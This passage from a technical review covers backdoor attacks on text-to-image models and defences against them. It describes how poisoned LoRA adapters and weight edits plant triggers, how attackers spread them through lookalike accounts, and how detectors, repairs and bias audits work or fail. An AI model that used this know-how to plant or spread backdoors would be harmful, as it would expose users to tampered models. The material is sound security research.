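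Adapters can easily learn an unwanted detail when they don't have to distinguish between two nearly identical prompts. Jang and colleagues' Silent Branding attack, for example, also used a LoRA adapter, which learned to draw a logo through ordinary training.

MasqLoRA reduces the conflict by moving the encoding of the trigger. Let $s_p$ be the cosine similarity between the trigger's encoding and the original encoding of the target, "cat", and let $s_n$ be its similarity to the original encoding of "car". The added loss is

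$$L_{\text{con}}=(1-s_p)^2+(1+s_n)^2 .$$

It falls as the trigger's encoding moves towards "cat" and away from "car". It can't reach zero, because that would require "cat" and "car" to have exactly opposite encodings, so training ends in a compromise between the two aims. Rickrolling also moves a trigger's encoding to a target, but MasqLoRA does so through an adapter and also trains a correction for the noise-predicting network. For the poisoned pairs, MasqLoRA gives extra weight to errors at the noisiest steps, which determine a picture's overall layout.

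With these changes, the success rate was 99.8 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6 percent for SDXL. For each of three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane), Lyu and colleagues generated 5,000 images from "a photo of a cool car" and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, classify them. That many images makes the rate precise for that prompt, but the test gives little evidence about longer prompts that real users might type.

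The adapter still worked well as advertised. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average CLIP similarity between image and text for prompts without the trigger was 31.4 with the backdoored adapter and 32.4 with a harmless one. The difference was smaller with SDXL.

MasqLoRA's adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was also larger than the one that failed under ordinary training, with 28 million weights instead of 15 million, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss. In a further test, the success rate was low when Lyu and colleagues trained MasqLoRA without the new loss, which suggests that the loss matters. The extra weights wouldn't necessarily make a file stand out, since LoRA files commonly range from 2 to 200 megabytes.

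In a second set of tests, the adapter was advertised as adding an artistic style, such as pixel art or ink wash. The trigger was the phrase "high-quality" together with the style's name, and the target was one of six kinds of prohibited content, such as gore. Success rates ranged from 75 to 88 percent.

These triggers are so ordinary that users would set them off by accident. That helps an attacker who wants to expose people to unwanted pictures, but it also makes the adapter easy to catch. People often add "high quality" to their prompts, and someone who asked for a cool car and got a cat would know something was wrong. A hidden bias, like the ones Naseh and colleagues planted, would attract less attention, but Lyu and colleagues tested only conspicuous changes.

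### Several adapters and other base models

Lyu and colleagues also loaded up to four MasqLoRA adapters at the same time.

| Adapters loaded | Success rate, objects | CLIP similarity, objects | Success rate, styles | CLIP similarity, styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.2 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

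The CLIP scores measure how well the adapters perform their advertised functions. These scores fell too, especially for style adapters, so a user who combines four adapters might blame poor pictures on the combination. Style adapters probably interfere with each other more because each one changes the whole picture.

All the adapters in this test had backdoors. A user is more likely to combine one poisoned adapter with harmless ones. Chen and colleagues tested this case with a different attack, PoisonLoRA. The backdoor usually survived when they merged the poisoned adapter with a harmless one at equal strength, but it weakened when the harmless adapter had more influence. The backdoor worked more often when the prompt included the poisoned adapter's activation word, which people who want its style will type anyway.

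An adapter's matrices must match the size of the matrices they correct, so a file made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 won't fit SDXL. Lyu and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each and didn't test whether either backdoor worked on other models of the same design. Many users would load the adapter on such a model, because sharing sites offer many fine-tuned versions of popular generators.

Chen and colleagues designed PoisonLoRA for that situation. During training, they repeatedly looked for a small change in the adapter's weights that would harm its performance, then adjusted the weights so that the adapter would perform well despite that change. This helps the adapter keep working on different base models and when users change its strength. They report that the backdoor remained highly effective on other base models and after more than five rounds of merging.

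### Two parts that are harmless separately

Some developers build an image generator from a text encoder and a noise-predicting network that they downloaded separately. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that splits a backdoor between the two.

When the altered text encoder detects the trigger, it replaces one vector in the prompt's encoding with a hidden marker and keeps the rest close to normal. Rickrolling's encoder instead turns the user's prompt into the attacker's prompt. The altered image generator has learned to produce the attacker's picture when it receives the marker. The attack needs both altered parts, because a clean encoder never produces the marker and a clean generator hasn't learned to respond to it.

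Jiang and colleagues tested this with a preset cartoon as the target, using a similarity score that gives identical pictures a 1. Pictures generated from prompts containing the trigger scored 0.11 with the altered generator and a clean encoder, and about 0.94 to 0.95 with both parts altered. When the target was Van Gogh's style, the attack with both parts altered succeeded about 94 percent of the time. For an altered encoder with a clean generator, they showed sample pictures as evidence that the backdoor stays inactive, but gave no success rate.

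The attack used 256 image-caption pairs and took about an hour of training. It worked with all nine combinations of three text encoders and three generators, including an encoder that its developers had customised with LoRA. Image quality on ordinary prompts was slightly worse than the clean model's, with an FID of 17.7 to 18.2 compared with 17.1.

Someone who checked each download separately would probably not find the backdoor. But the attack works only if the victim downloads both altered parts. If one developer in 100 chose each part, and the choices were independent, only one in 10,000 would have both. Jiang and colleagues say they designed the attack to be controllable and stay hidden, and accept that it will activate less often. It would suit an attacker who knows which parts a particular developer plans to combine, or who can persuade people to use them together.

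### EvilEdit: a backdoor without training data

An attacker who has the model's weights may not need pictures at all. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, changed the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ directly. For a trigger vector $c_{\text{tr}}$ and a target vector $c_{\text{ta}}$, the method looks for a new matrix $W^{*}$ that minimises

$$\left\|W^{*}c_{\text{tr}}-Wc_{\text{ta}}\right\|_2^2+\lambda\left\|W^{*}-W\right\|_F^2 .$$

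The first term makes the new matrix treat the trigger as the old one treated the target. The second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A formula gives the exact minimum, so the attacker doesn't have to train the model. If the trigger is "beautiful cat", additional terms keep the results for "beautiful" alone and "cat" alone nearly unchanged.

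Wang and colleagues made "beautiful cat" produce a zebra in all 1,000 test images from a single short prompt. The edit took about a second on one graphics card and changed 2.2 percent of the weights in the noise-predicting network. FID on ordinary prompts rose only from 16.16 to 16.29. The backdoor still worked most of the time after 1,500 steps of further fine-tuning.

EvilEdit also suggests a limit to Lyu and colleagues' explanation of semantic conflict. For each backdoor, its formula changes each matrix by a rank-one correction, which is lower in rank than a typical LoRA adapter. A low rank therefore doesn't prevent a model from treating "cat" and "beautiful cat" very differently. The difficulty seems to be finding such a correction through ordinary training on pictures.

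Wang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both tested earlier attacks for comparison, and their results differ considerably.

| Attack | In its own paper | Tested by Wang and colleagues | Tested by Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, objects | 66–73% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| Personalisation | 99.3% with a new token | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| MasqLoRA | 99.8% | Not tested | 99.8% |

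The lower rates for personalisation probably come from retraining existing tokens, at least in Wang and colleagues' test, which changed the whole noise-predicting network. Huang and colleagues compared their 99.3 percent rate with 69.4 percent for BadT2I. The 69.4 percent is exactly the average of the rates for Zhai and colleagues' two object backdoors, so the comparison seems to combine results from different tests. The rates show that all of these attacks can work, but small differences in the rates are little evidence that one attack works better than another.

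### Why the obstacles to web poisoning don't apply

An attacker who puts pictures on the web has to get them past filters and captioning models and into a training set that someone else controls. The attacks in this section avoid this because the attacker makes the file that the victim loads. MasqLoRA's captions stay as the attacker wrote them, and no CLIP filter or hash check screens the pictures.

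The attacker also controls how much of the training set is poisoned, which clean pictures it includes, and the training loss, so clean data doesn't dilute the poison. EvilEdit doesn't use a training set. If a backdoor fails or damages ordinary pictures, the attacker can adjust it and try again before publishing, whereas someone poisoning the web may wait months to learn whether an attack worked.

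The attacker's main remaining problem is getting people to use the file. For a full model, Wang and colleagues suggest an account name that looks much like a trusted one, such as "runwaym1" for "runwayml". An adapter needs less deception, because users already expect to download adapters from strangers. But it competes with a huge number of others, so Chen and colleagues imagine an attacker who offers a free imitation of a popular paid adapter. In their pilot, benign-looking variants of popular adapters received more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. Chen and colleagues also uploaded poisoned adapters, which they kept private and then deleted, and the sharing sites' upload checks failed to flag them.

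A backdoored adapter affects only the people who load it, while a successful attack on a major model's training data could reach everyone who uses that model. Unloading the adapter removes the backdoor, because the original weights are still there. But if someone merges the adapter into a model and saves the result, people who download the merged model have no separate file to remove.

Chen and colleagues compare this kind of spread to a virus. The comparison is a little strong, because the backdoor can't copy itself. It spreads only when people merge and republish it, and each merge can weaken it. But those people may be well-known creators whom others trust, and they wouldn't know they were passing on a backdoor.

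## Detecting prompts that set off a backdoor

Someone who downloads a model or adapter from a stranger can't try every word and phrase that might be a trigger. A more practical defence is to check each prompt as it arrives and block the ones that seem to set off a backdoor. The detector compares the internal signals or pictures the model produces for a new prompt with those it produces for ordinary prompts, and flags the prompt if they differ too much. This works without knowing the trigger in advance.

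Most of these detectors need white-box access, so they suit people who run a model on their own computers. They also need a set of harmless prompts to establish what is normal.

### Attention maps that look alike

In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed what they believe was the first detector of prompts that set off a backdoor in text-to-image models. It uses cross-attention maps, which show where in the picture each token has the most influence. In a clean model, the maps for "dog" and "sofa" are strongest in different places. A trigger that replaces the whole picture suppresses the influence of the other words, and their maps resemble the trigger's.

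The simpler of T2IShield's two tests measures how much the maps differ from one another:

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\|M^{(i)}-\bar M\right\|_F .$$

$M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$, averaged over the denoising steps, and $\bar M$ is the average of all $L$ maps. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If all the maps were identical, $F$ would be zero, so the detector flags a prompt when $F$ is low.

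The values for clean and triggered prompts overlapped considerably, so the second test also uses the covariance of the maps, which describes how they vary together. A classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts then separates the two groups. T2IShield reached an F1 score of 88.9 percent, which combines the share of triggered prompts it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. But the triggered training prompts came from the same two attacks as the test prompts, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, so the score is weak evidence of how well T2IShield detects unfamiliar attacks.

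After T2IShield flags a prompt, it searches for the trigger by cutting the prompt in half and generating a picture from each half. It keeps the half whose picture still resembles the original and repeats the process until one token is left, which takes four rounds for a 16-token prompt. If neither half gives a similar picture, the program treats the flag as a false alarm. This could fail with a composite trigger such as Naseh and colleagues' "doctor" and "reading". If the cut separates the two words, neither half contains the whole trigger, and the program may dismiss a genuine alarm.

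### Pictures that stay too similar

*UFID* (2024) describes a black-box detector, which needs only the model's images. It generates images from several variations of a prompt and compares every pair. The images form a graph in which each link represents the similarity of two images, and the graph's density is in effect the average similarity across all pairs. Changes in wording normally change the image, but if a trigger always produces the same cartoon, the images remain similar and the density is high.

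This works best when the backdoor controls the whole picture. BadT2I's pixel backdoor adds the same patch to the corner each time, but the rest of the picture can vary. *UFID* also reports that detection gets worse when the backdoor sometimes produces normal pictures.

Another difficulty is that changing the prompt may break the trigger. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses this effect as a defense. In one example, a backdoored model draws a chow chow for "beautiful car" but a normal car for the misspelled "beautful car". Such small changes often reduced the attack success rate from 100 percent to zero. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that this method prevents the backdoor from activating but doesn't detect triggered prompts, so users would keep running a compromised model without knowing it.

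### One word with too much influence

NaviT2I, a detector from Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, looks for a word that changes the network's internal signals more than its meaning would explain. The program blanks out one token at a time, skipping very common words such as "the", and calculates

$$V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{D(c,c_k)} .$$

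Here $c$ is the prompt, and $c_k$ is the prompt without token $k$. $\delta$ measures how much the activations in the noise-predicting network change, and $D$ measures how much the text encoding changes. The prompt's score is the largest $V_k$ divided by the average of the values below the top quarter.

Suppose six words have values of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4. The average of the lowest four is 1.95, so the score is $2.4/1.95\approx1.2$. If the last word were a trigger with a value of 9, the score would be about 4.6.

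NaviT2I runs only the first denoising step for each version of the prompt, because the words influence the image most at that step. Zhai, Li and colleagues checked this by switching between a clean and a triggered prompt partway through generation. The final image matched the earlier prompt, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps.

Using a single step also saves time. A typical caption in the tests had six words to blank out, so the method needed seven passes through the network, compared with 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, the three methods took about 1.2, 7.5 and 33 seconds per prompt, respectively.

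Zhai, Li and colleagues tested detectors against eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50 percent. NaviT2I averaged 96.3 percent, compared with 78.0 for the better version of T2IShield and 69.3 for UFID. The two older methods did well against some backdoors that replaced the whole picture, but often scored close to 50 percent when a backdoor changed only an object or a patch.

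### Departures from the normal path

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, a preprint from September 2026, presents NDDL, a method that learns how generation from clean prompts normally proceeds from one denoising step to the next and measures departures from that path. T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I instead start from assumptions about how a backdoor behaves.

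At each step $t$, the program summarises the cross-attention, the latent code and the predicted noise in a list of numbers, $r_t$. The list includes how widely attention is spread over the words and how much the latent code has changed since the previous step. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, uses $r_t$ and the step number to predict the next list, $\hat r_{t+1}$. The error is

$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\left\|r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\right\|_2^2,$$

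where $d$ is the number of entries in the list. The program averages this error over several short windows of steps, $W_1,\ldots,W_n$. The anomaly score of a prompt $p$ is the highest of these averages:

$$S(p)=\max_i\;\frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{t\in W_i}E_t .$$

The windows make a brief disturbance easier to detect. If a backdoor disturbed only five of 50 steps, averaging over all 50 would reduce the extra error to a tenth of its size.

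A prompt raises an alarm if

$$S(p)>\lambda_1,\qquad \lambda_1=\mu+m\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for a separate set of clean prompts. The defender chooses $m$. If the clean scores had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, setting $m=3$ would put the threshold at 1.6. A higher $m$ gives fewer false alarms but misses more triggered prompts.

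The preprint's mathematics also shows that this method could miss a backdoor with a small enough effect. Suppose the small network's error on normal steps is at most $\eta$ and a backdoor adds a disturbance of size $\|\delta\|$. The error is then at most $\eta$ for a clean prompt and at least $\|\delta\|-\eta$ for a triggered one. These ranges are guaranteed not to overlap only if $\|\delta\|>2\eta$.

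Against BadT2I, accuracy was between 58.7 and 63.5 percent with any one of the three kinds of signal and 99 percent with all three combined.

NDDL can also locate the trigger by replacing each word in turn with common words such as "the" or "with" and checking whether the score falls. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it found every trigger token in 96 to 99 percent of prompts when the trigger was a word, a short phrase or an odd character, and in 89.2 percent when the trigger was a whole sentence.

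### Five detectors on the same prompts

The preprint compares NDDL with four other detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It tests them against five attacks, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each. One of the attacks, STEBA, and one of the detectors, STEDF, come from Pan et al. STEBA is a faster way of inserting backdoors, while STEDF looks for characteristic patterns in a model's weights and in its behaviour across denoising steps.

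| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| T2IShield | 84.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| STEDF | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 89.3% |
| NDDL | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

The figures are accuracies, and guessing would score 50 percent. UFID did hardly better than that on STEBA, classifying about 1,054 of 2,000 prompts correctly. NaviT2I misclassified about one prompt in five on the same attack. Pan et al. report a detection rate of up to 99.8 percent for STEDF, but in this comparison STEDF was less accurate on STEBA, their own attack, than on any other.

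NDDL led STEDF by 7.5 percentage points on STEBA, and the two were within two points of each other on the other four attacks.

NDDL's accuracy was similar on SDXL, at 97.2 to 98.7 percent, but NaviT2I's accuracy on STEBA fell to 70.8 percent. The preprint tested only Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of the older U-Net to predict noise. UFID was 42.2 percent accurate, NaviT2I 83.8 percent and NDDL 91.2 percent. NDDL had been 98.2 percent accurate against the same attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5. UFID did worse than guessing, possibly because Stable Diffusion 3.5 is sensitive to changes in the prompt, as Zhai, Li and colleagues found in their own tests.

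NDDL's developers wrote the preprint, chose the attacks and ran the competing methods themselves, which is a reason to compare their results with those from other groups.

### Disturbing attention and tracking noise

Two other detectors from 2026 use different signals. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, from April, describes SET, which deliberately disturbs the cross-attention layers and measures the response. It multiplies the table of attention scores, $A$, by a number $\lambda$ before the softmax:

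$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda A)\,V .$$

Attention concentrates on the words with the highest scores when $\lambda$ is above 1 and spreads more evenly when $\lambda$ is below 1. SET measures how much the output changes at several values of $\lambda$ and learns the region where the responses to clean prompts usually lie. It flags any prompt whose response falls outside that region.

SET measures distance from normal in any direction because a triggered prompt can produce a stronger or weaker response than a clean one, depending on the attack. T2IShield checks only one direction. In the same paper, T2IShield's covariance test had an AUROC of 5.5 percent against IBA, an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure, so it almost always ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. The two groups differed in the opposite direction from the one T2IShield checks.

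SET had an average AUROC of 95.1 percent over five attacks, but its average accuracy was 84.8 percent. It was 97 to 99 percent accurate on Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, and about 65 percent accurate on EvilEdit and IBA. Its AUROC on IBA was 92.9 percent, so the scores ranked most prompts correctly but the alarm threshold was set wrong. A defender with only clean prompts could not easily discover that the threshold was wrong.

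Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, measure how much the predicted noise changes between neighbouring denoising steps:

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big).$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two predictions for prompt $c$. A triggered prompt often causes a sudden jump as the model's output shifts towards the attacker's picture. The detector learns a limit for each step from 500 clean prompts and flags a prompt if any monitored step exceeds its limit.

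This method needs only a record of the model's noise predictions, not its weights. Wang, Gu and colleagues imagine a company giving these records to an outside auditor under a contract, so the auditor would have to trust that the records are genuine.

The new method averaged 86.1 percent accuracy over five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 75.1 percent for NaviT2I. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, another transformer model, it was 76.7 percent accurate against BadT2I with a one-character trigger and 85.4 percent with a sentence, while NaviT2I was about 51 percent accurate for both. NaviT2I did much better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 in the NDDL preprint, but that test used Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder. A detector that does well against one attack on a newer model may therefore not do as well against an attack on a different component.

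### Published scores disagree

The same detectors get very different scores in different papers. EvilEdit is the clearest example.

| Detector, tested on EvilEdit | NDDL preprint | Zhai, Li and colleagues | *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | *Backdoor Sentinel* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 62.5% | 47.2% | 51.8% | 54.2% |
| T2IShield | 85.3% | 50.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| NaviT2I | 94.8% | 71.7% | 61.2% | 63.4% |

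For T2IShield, the last three columns use the covariance test. The NDDL preprint doesn't say which version of T2IShield it used. The 85.3 percent it reports for T2IShield is hard to reconcile with the finding by three other groups that the method did no better than guessing. NaviT2I also scored at least 23 points higher in the NDDL preprint than in the other papers, including the one by NaviT2I's developers.

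The gap for T2IShield also appears in its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain it. The base model and prompts may explain part of the gap. The other three papers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and captions from the MS-COCO photo collection, while the NDDL preprint used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts from DiffusionDB.

The choice of clean prompts can also make a test easier. In the EvilEdit test in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, all the triggered prompts mentioned cats, while the clean ones were random captions, so a detector could gain some accuracy by reacting to mentions of cats. Zhai, Li and colleagues avoided this by using captions about cats for both the triggered and the clean prompts.

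Each of the four papers reports the best average score for its own method. The NDDL preprint is useful because it tests five detectors under the same conditions, but its figures of 97 to 99 percent may overstate performance on other prompts and models. NaviT2I's lead over UFID and T2IShield on EvilEdit is more reliable because it appears in all four papers.

### Triggers and slants that are harder to find

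Zhai, Li and colleagues also tried to build a backdoor that would evade their own detector, using a style of writing as the trigger. It worked on only 28.5 percent of triggered prompts and was also triggered by 16.3 percent of clean ones, so they didn't count it as a successful attack. In February 2026, however, Chen, Jiang and colleagues reported a backdoor triggered by a meaning, however the user words it, in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They reported detection rates of only 2 to 25.8 percent for T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I.

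The result suggests that a detector can't rely on finding one suspicious word, or on slight changes to the prompt preventing the backdoor from activating. Methods that learn normal behaviour, such as NDDL, don't depend on a particular word in the same way and may do better, but this is a guess because the five attacks in the NDDL comparison don't include a trigger of this kind.

All five attacks also make conspicuous changes, such as turning a cat into a zebra or a car into a cat, and none inserts a subtle social bias. Any single picture from Naseh and colleagues' doctor backdoor could have come from a clean model, so even a detector that has learned the normal denoising path well may miss it.

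Some evidence suggests that milder changes are harder to detect. Zhai, Li and colleagues tested NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion 3.5 against two versions of Rickrolling. Accuracy was 88.7 percent when the trigger replaced the whole prompt and 74.3 percent when it changed only an attribute such as the style. A change in how often the model depicts doctors with dark skin could be milder still, but the test didn't include one.

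A bias without a trigger is a different problem for NDDL, which learns what is normal by running the suspect model on harmless prompts. If the model has learned to put a logo in pictures of all kinds, as in the Silent Branding attack, the logo will also affect the examples of normal behaviour, and no particular group of prompts will stand out.

### How many alarms are real

The tests use equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, but triggers are likely to be much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of triggered prompts and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of clean ones, and one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. Out of a million prompts, 100 contain the trigger, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, or 9,999 clean prompts. The share of alarms that are real is

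$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx0.0098,$$

or about 1 percent.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. A test with 1,000 clean prompts is too small to show a rate that low. Even if the test produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, or about 3,000 false alarms in a million prompts.

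NaviT2I's published settings allow many more false alarms. Its threshold is 1.2 standard deviations above the average clean score, so about 11.5 percent of clean prompts will exceed it if the clean scores follow the bell curve the method assumes. The published results also suggest a high rate of false alarms. Against the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt, NaviT2I had an AUROC of 99.9 percent but an accuracy of 91.2 percent. If it caught all 500 triggered prompts, its 88 errors were all false alarms, which is 17.6 percent of the clean prompts.

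The defender can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but will miss more triggers if the scores of clean and triggered prompts overlap. If the downloaded model has no backdoor, every alarm is false, and the defender doesn't know in advance whether it has one.

False alarms do little harm if a program only rewords the flagged prompt or sends it to another model, because most users would hardly notice. They are much more serious if they lead a company to withdraw a model or accuse the person who published it.

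A defender can also learn more by comparing many alarms than by examining one. In the example, the 99 genuine alarms would all involve the same trigger, while the 9,999 false ones would probably involve many different words. If the defender identified the most suspicious words in every flagged prompt, the trigger might stand out because it appeared so often. It would be harder to spot if the detector also tended to flag certain harmless words, or if the trigger were a meaning that users expressed in many ways.

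### Removing the backdoor

Once a defender has found a genuine trigger, the next step is to stop it from working. If the backdoor is in a separate adapter, unloading the file is enough. For a full model, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used existing concept-editing methods to disable the trigger. They report that this worked on 99 percent of triggered samples, but the figure covers only cases where T2IShield had located the trigger correctly.

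Erasing a trigger can also damage how the model draws the words in it. If "beautiful dog" makes the model draw a zebra, removing that association may leave it unable to draw a beautiful dog. Wang, Gu and colleagues found this damage when they used an editing method called UCE against the EvilEdit attack. The attack success rate fell from 46.8 to 0.6 percent, but FID on clean prompts rose from 36 to 112. FID here measures the distance from a clean model's pictures, so higher values are worse.

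Their own repair method doesn't need to locate the trigger. It starts with one flagged prompt, from which a language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original description. The compromised model and a clean reference model each generate a picture for every version. The repair then fine-tunes the compromised model to make the following loss small:

$$L=\left\|\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c)-\epsilon\right\|_2^2+\lambda\cos\!\big(\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c),\;\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{poison},t},t,c)\big).$$

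Here $x_{\text{ref},t}$ and $x_{\text{poison},t}$ are noisy versions of the reference model's picture and the compromised model's picture, and $c$ is the prompt with the trigger. The first term is the ordinary training loss on the reference model's picture, which trains the model to draw the normal subject for the triggered prompt. The second term pushes the noise predictions for the two pictures apart, which disrupts denoising towards the attacker's picture. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

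The training uses only the part of the denoising process where the detector found the disturbance. It took about three minutes on an A100 graphics card. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Backdoor | Attack success rate, before | Attack success rate, after | FID on clean prompts, before | FID on clean prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-character trigger | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
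| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Personalisation | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |
| Average | 84.9% | 1.5% | 42.9 | 42.4 |

The repair removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. The backdoor's average success rate was 23.2 percent after UCE and 48.5 percent after REFACT, another editing method. Wang, Gu and colleagues also tested prompts that each contained five copies of the one-character trigger, and the backdoor worked only about 0.1 percent of the time.

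The repair made pictures for clean prompts worse in three of the four models. The average FID hardly changed because the repair greatly improved the fourth model, which the personalisation attack had badly damaged.

The method also needs a clean reference model. Someone who only wants ordinary pictures could use that model instead of the compromised one. Repair makes more sense for a company that has fine-tuned the compromised model on its own data and wants to keep the result. The reference can be an older model. Wang, Gu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 even when they repaired SDXL.

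They didn't test the repair on a planted social bias, where the choice of reference model would matter more. A picture of a dog is enough to correct a model that draws a zebra when asked for a dog, but no single picture of a doctor can show the right mix of doctors. The repair would train the model on the mix that the reference model draws, including any bias the reference model learned from its own training data.

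## What outsiders can verify about a released image generator

The repair method of Wang, Gu and colleagues starts from a flagged prompt and a clean reference model. Most users, auditors and regulators who want to check an image generator have neither. They have the downloaded model, or only a website that runs it, and want to know whether its pictures are biased and whether someone biased them on purpose. The model's pictures are the easiest evidence to collect.

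### Measuring bias without knowing what to look for

*Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* proposes three measures for an auditor who has no particular bias in mind. For two of them, the captioning model BLIP describes each picture, and a program compares the objects in the caption with those in the prompt.

Distribution bias shows whether a few unrequested objects dominate the pictures. The program counts how often each of $M$ objects appears, sorts the counts, and rescales them so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. It then calculates the area under the curve of rescaled counts $\tilde n_i$:

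$$B_D=\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}\frac{\tilde n_i+\tilde n_{i+1}}{2}.$$

Despite the name, a higher value means less bias. If five objects appear 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 times, the area is 2.0. If the most common object appears 50 times instead of 10, the area falls to 0.75.

Jaccard hallucination compares the set of objects in each prompt, $X_i$, with the set in the resulting picture, $Y_i$, and averages the mismatch over $N$ pictures:

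$$H_J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{|X_i\cap Y_i|}{|X_i\cup Y_i|}\right).$$

Suppose a prompt asks for an apple on a table and the picture also shows a tree. One of the three objects doesn't match the prompt, so the picture scores one third. A missing apple would also raise the score.

The generative miss rate, $M_G$, is the share of pictures that an image classifier does not recognise as what the prompt requested.

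The researchers planted known biases in four models and tested the measures on them. In the milder version, "burger" triggered McDonald's branding, "coffee" triggered Starbucks branding and "drink" triggered Coca-Cola branding. In the extreme version, the brands could also appear without those words. Including the clean originals, the test covered 12 models and 72,709 images. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

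| Prompts | Version | Distribution bias (lower is more biased) | Jaccard hallucination | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contain a trigger | Clean | 12.1 | 0.73 | 1.1% |
| All contain a trigger | Mild | 4.3 | 0.85 | 8.1% |
| All contain a trigger | Extreme | 3.7 | 0.91 | 24.2% |
| General | Clean | 7.1 | 0.66 | 1.6% |
| General | Mild | 7.8 | 0.71 | 5.1% |
| General | Extreme | 7.1 | 0.79 | 29.2% |

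When every prompt contained a trigger, all three measures moved in the expected direction. In the general prompt set, only about nine of the 369 prompts (2.4 percent) contained one, and the distribution score made the mildly poisoned model look slightly less biased than the clean one. The score was more misleading for another model, DeepFloyd. It rose from 6.7 for the clean version to 14.9 for the extreme one (higher means less biased), which made the most heavily poisoned version look by far the least biased.

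The word counts behind the scores were more useful. For burger prompts, "McDonalds" appeared 933 times in the captions for the mildly poisoned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and never in those for the clean model. Even with the general prompts, "green" rose from 29 mentions to 212 and "cup" from 31 to 223, which suggests Starbucks imagery. An auditor could spot that change only by comparing the model with a clean copy.

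These brands are much easier to notice than the biases that Naseh and colleagues planted. A short automatic caption may mention a doctor and a book without describing the doctor's skin. A later version of the method also deletes common colour words from the captions because they distorted the scores, so it would miss a yellow wall.

That later version comes from Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They tested 103 public models with three pictures of each of 100 objects, and combined the measures into one score:

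$$B_{\log}=-\big(\ln B_D+\ln(1-H_J)+\ln(1-M_G)\big).$$

A higher score means more bias. General-purpose models averaged −1.60, while models for art and anime averaged about −1.15. An anime model had the highest score, 3.37, and its pictures failed to show the requested object 79 percent of the time.

A model with a high bias score may be doing exactly what its users want. A model trained to draw one set of characters will also draw them for many unrelated prompts, and Vice and colleagues point out that such biases are often intentional. Scores also vary among official releases. SDXL scored −1.45, which is more biased than the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4 at −1.64. A high score is a reason to look at a model's pictures, but it is almost no evidence of tampering.

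### How many pictures a test needs

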